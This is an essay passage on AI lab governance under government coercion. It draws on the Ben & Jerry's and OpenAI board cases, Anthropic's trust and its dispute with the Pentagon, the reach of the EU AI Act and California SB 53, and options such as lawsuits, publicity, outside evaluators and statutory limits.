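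In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories was inconsistent with its values. The independent directors had pushed this through against Unilever's wishes. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of their location, so the licensee couldn't stop selling in the territories and continue in the rest of the country.

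More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it had also just published disappointing results. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the boycott's effect on the share price.

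After Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell it there in June 2022. The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, which imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors. The limit removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

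Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. Other scholars read the history differently. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, found that the independent board was "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the mission and far more effective than contractual promises. The new owner removed the independent directors after she wrote, which weakens her case, though two decades is still a long time for any company to keep such a promise.

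For an AI lab, the most worrying part of this story is the role governments played. Applying general laws, the states sold their holdings in Ben & Jerry's parent, and the parent overrode the guardians. The states didn't order Ben & Jerry's itself to do anything. Officials who can't reach a lab's trustees could pressure its owners in the same way.

#### OpenAI in November 2023

A non-profit board of six controlled OpenAI's business and had no duty to make money for its investors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the business and had committed up to $13 billion, got only a few minutes' notice of the dismissal. During the crisis that followed, which lasted less than a week, OpenAI's chief strategy officer protested that the directors could not have a duty to let the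 company die. One of them replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. Seven hundred of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter on November 20 saying they would follow him unless he came back and the board resigned. Two days later the board gave in, and all but one of its members agreed to leave. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and then regretted it, and Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced him, both later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors almost wiped out the investors and may well have left OpenAI less safe.

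That conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that the directors acted to protect safety. Their public statement was about Altman's candour, and Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may simply have disliked him. It's also impossible to know how OpenAI would have behaved if the directors hadn't fired him.

### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, the third being Anthropic. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling trust and foundation need profits to fund their charitable work, and Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors to override. These exclusions are reasonable, but three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail. Public failures are also easier to find than successes, since nobody outside Ben & Jerry's would have noticed most of the years in which its arrangement worked.

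The two failures also fit another explanation, which is that the guardians had less power than their legal documents suggested. Unilever could hand over the Israeli business without the board's consent, and OpenAI's researchers could take their skills to Microsoft. In practice, the guardians did answer to the people who controlled the money and the talent. An AI lab's trustees would face the same kind of people if they tried to stop a profitable model, so I expect them to do too little more often than too much.

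Anthropic's investor override is supposed to prevent a similar disaster by letting a large majority of stockholders change or end the trust. Fried and Reiter expect the threat of an override to make the trustees cautious, but they doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really in danger, partly because the investors would fear public criticism. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy the arrangement if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

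The override makes the trustees accountable to stockholders, who are a small and unusually wealthy part of humanity. It also lets a hostile government threaten the trustees by driving down the share price. Trustees whom nobody could remove would find it easier to resist such pressure, but just as easy to persist in a mistake.

### The democratic objection

Some critics object to any private lab having the final say, whoever sits on its board. They argue that elected governments should decide military and security policy, and that a lab takes part of that decision for itself when it forbids certain uses. They conclude that labs should not have legal structures that protect such refusals from the government.

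Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, made the best-known version of this argument in March 2026. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that defence companies which go beyond the law in choosing their customers want a "corporatocracy". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that nobody could put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company", according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

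Hardly anyone in the dispute denied that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei accepted this in a statement that SecurityWeek quotes.

Luckey argues that even a term as innocuous as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the term is in a contract, the supplier gets a say in those judgments. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael worried a refusal in the middle of an operation might put troops at risk.

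In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei replied that a private company can choose what to sell and that the Pentagon could use another contractor. The podcast host Rob Wiblin develops this reply in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). He says that democracy requires the public to choose its leaders, but doesn't require anyone to supply whatever those leaders want, on the leaders' terms, under threat of ruin. He adds that the Pentagon soon accepted from OpenAI the termination terms it had found intolerable from Anthropic.

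Luckey himself weakened the objection a little when he said, in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), that somebody with more tact could probably have got something equivalent to Anthropic's policies. If so, the policies themselves can't have been a serious threat to democracy.

Amodei's reply works only if the military can find another supplier. Officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months, or perhaps longer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by September. In October, however, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the replacements were adequate. If the military can replace a supplier in half a year, the supplier has caused a delay, which is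 a normal risk of buying from private companies. A lab whose model nobody else could match would have something close to a veto, and Luckey's objection would be much stronger.

Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that labs should go unprotected, because an elected government can break the law. Lin ruled that this one had done so by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits, since they would restrain a less scrupulous successor.

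Legislators can also set the limits themselves, and Amodei told CBS News that this was Congress's job in the long run. According to CBS News, the Pentagon replied that federal law already bars it from surveilling Americans en masse and that its internal policies already restrict autonomous weapons. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael said. But Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy commercial data on Americans' movements and politics, which AI can now analyse in bulk. The department can also rewrite its own policies. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the department has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its work on assessing civilian harm.

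Public opinion favored Anthropic. In a YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cites, Americans who backed letting AI companies set limits on the military outnumbered those who wanted the military to have a free hand by almost two to one. A poll doesn't have the force of law, but this one makes it harder for Luckey to claim that he is defending the will of the people.

The replies make a good case that a lab may refuse a contract and stay in business, but not that it may escape its government's authority altogether. If Congress passed the law on military AI that Amodei asked for, a lab outside that authority could ignore it too. There is also little reason to trust a lab's private judgment that far. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* notes that Anthropic relaxed its own safety policy in the same week that it stood up to the Pentagon. PauseAI, which campaigns for binding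 regulation, concludes that neither companies nor governments should have sole charge of AI.

### Which laws still apply to a lab that leaves

A lab that moved abroad would still have regulators, because some AI laws apply to any company that sells models in the places they cover. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one with no office there. Before doing so, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the European Commission's AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

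A lab that moved from San Francisco to Zurich would therefore have the same duties to the Commission as before. The Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. The representative has documents but no power over the model weights, so these penalties work only on a lab that wants European customers. Constantin notes that the Act excludes defence entirely, so it would not have helped in the Pentagon dispute either.

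California's SB 53 applies regardless of where a company is incorporated. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. California's courts could probably hear a case against a foreign lab with many customers in the state, but a $1 million penalty is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing.

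SB 53 also protects staff who report catastrophic risks, and a lab's departure could do the most harm to this protection. California employment law generally protects people who work in California, so a researcher who moved to Zurich with the lab would have to rely mostly on Swiss law, which protects whistleblowers poorly. Regulators often learn a company's secrets from its employees, so even if California kept its authority over the lab, it might lose its best source of information.

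None of these laws gives a foreign regulator the power to stop a model quickly everywhere. Suppose a lab discovers that a model it released can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and its managers hesitate to withdraw it. A responsible government would want the model off that day. The export letter of June 12, whatever its merits, got two models switched off immediately because Anthropic's managers and most of its computers were within the government's reach. If the weights were in three countries and foreign trustees had to approve any change, a justified order might take weeks to carry out.

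An exception for genuine safety orders would be as hard to draft as a duress clause. If the lab's own directors decided which orders were genuine, the public would be relying on their judgment when an honest answer would hurt the directors most.

### Resisting without escaping oversight

A lab can resist coercion in other ways that leave the government able to regulate it. Of these, going to court has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic overturned one of its two designations this way, and the case made Michael's memo and his emails with Amodei public. A judge also decides who is right, so no one has to trust the lab to judge its own case. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, and a lawsuit can do little about an order that is harmful but lawful.

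**Publishing a government's demands** can bring a lab allies. Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Microsoft supported its challenge to the designation, according to Wiblin. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* describes how more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy experts asked Congress to investigate. Publicity also affected OpenAI's behaviour. PauseAI reports that after street protests and a boycott petition with more than 2.5 million signatures, Altman said OpenAI would amend its Pentagon agreement to rule out intentional surveillance of Americans.

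Publicity can hurt a lab, since Michael's memo treated Anthropic's statements to the press as part of the risk the company posed. A lab might provoke less anger if its charter required it to publish government demands, because the reports would then be routine. Proton's practice of publishing yearly counts of Swiss orders is a modest precedent, though it gives only totals.

**Outside evaluators** who work inside a lab could notice if it dropped a safeguard without announcing it. In October 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR had seen material that Anthropic withheld from the public, and it criticised some of the company's reasoning while agreeing with the main conclusion. The review is good evidence that an evaluator can check a lab's claims about its own models, but not that one could expose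 a secret deal with the Pentagon, which would require a security clearance and permission to speak.

Evaluators can also grow too friendly with the people they watch. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stations examiners at large banks, and in 2012 it dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner who had spent seven months at Goldman Sachs. She had secretly recorded her colleagues, and in excerpts that journalists published in 2014, some of the examiners sounded reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account. A lab's evaluators would be less likely to develop this reluctance if the lab could neither choose them nor end their access.

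Statutory limits on use would best answer the democratic objection, because elected legislators would set them and they would bind every supplier. Duffy argues in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that a company's terms of service should not set the legal limits on AI in war or surveillance. She notes that if the Pentagon broke its agreement with OpenAI, the company's only remedy would be to end the contract. Congress can hold hearings, demand information and cut off money. By the February deadline, however, its main contribution had been a letter from four senators asking the two sides to keep talking.

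Congress has limited military surveillance before. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme meant to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The programme closed, but journalists later reported that some of its projects had continued at the NSA under other names. A statute on AI surveillance would need inspectors who could see classified work, or the surveillance it prohibited might also continue in secret.

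Toh and Mullins suggest reducing the military's dependence on AI companies by rebuilding the government's own ability to develop and oversee the technology, especially the data systems behind it. A government that could do more for itself would have less reason to coerce a lab but also less need to listen to one, so statutory limits would matter more.

If labs adopted common terms, the government would find it harder to punish one lab by buying from another. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI, xAI and Google would sell to it on looser terms. When Google left the Pentagon's drone-imagery project after its employees' protests in 2018, Palantir quickly took over the work, as Toh and Mullins recount.

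Companies have occasionally adopted similar restrictions at about the same time. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced within days of each other that they would not sell facial recognition to American police, at least temporarily. Microsoft said it was not already selling the technology to police and would not start until a national law was in place. Police could still buy it from smaller firms such as Clearview AI. If the leading AI labs all refused to supply AI for autonomous weapons, the military would have no equally good supplier, at least for a while. But an explicit agreement between competitors about whom to supply could break antitrust law. It would also give a few executives the veto Luckey fears, so labs that want common terms would do better to ask Congress to write them.
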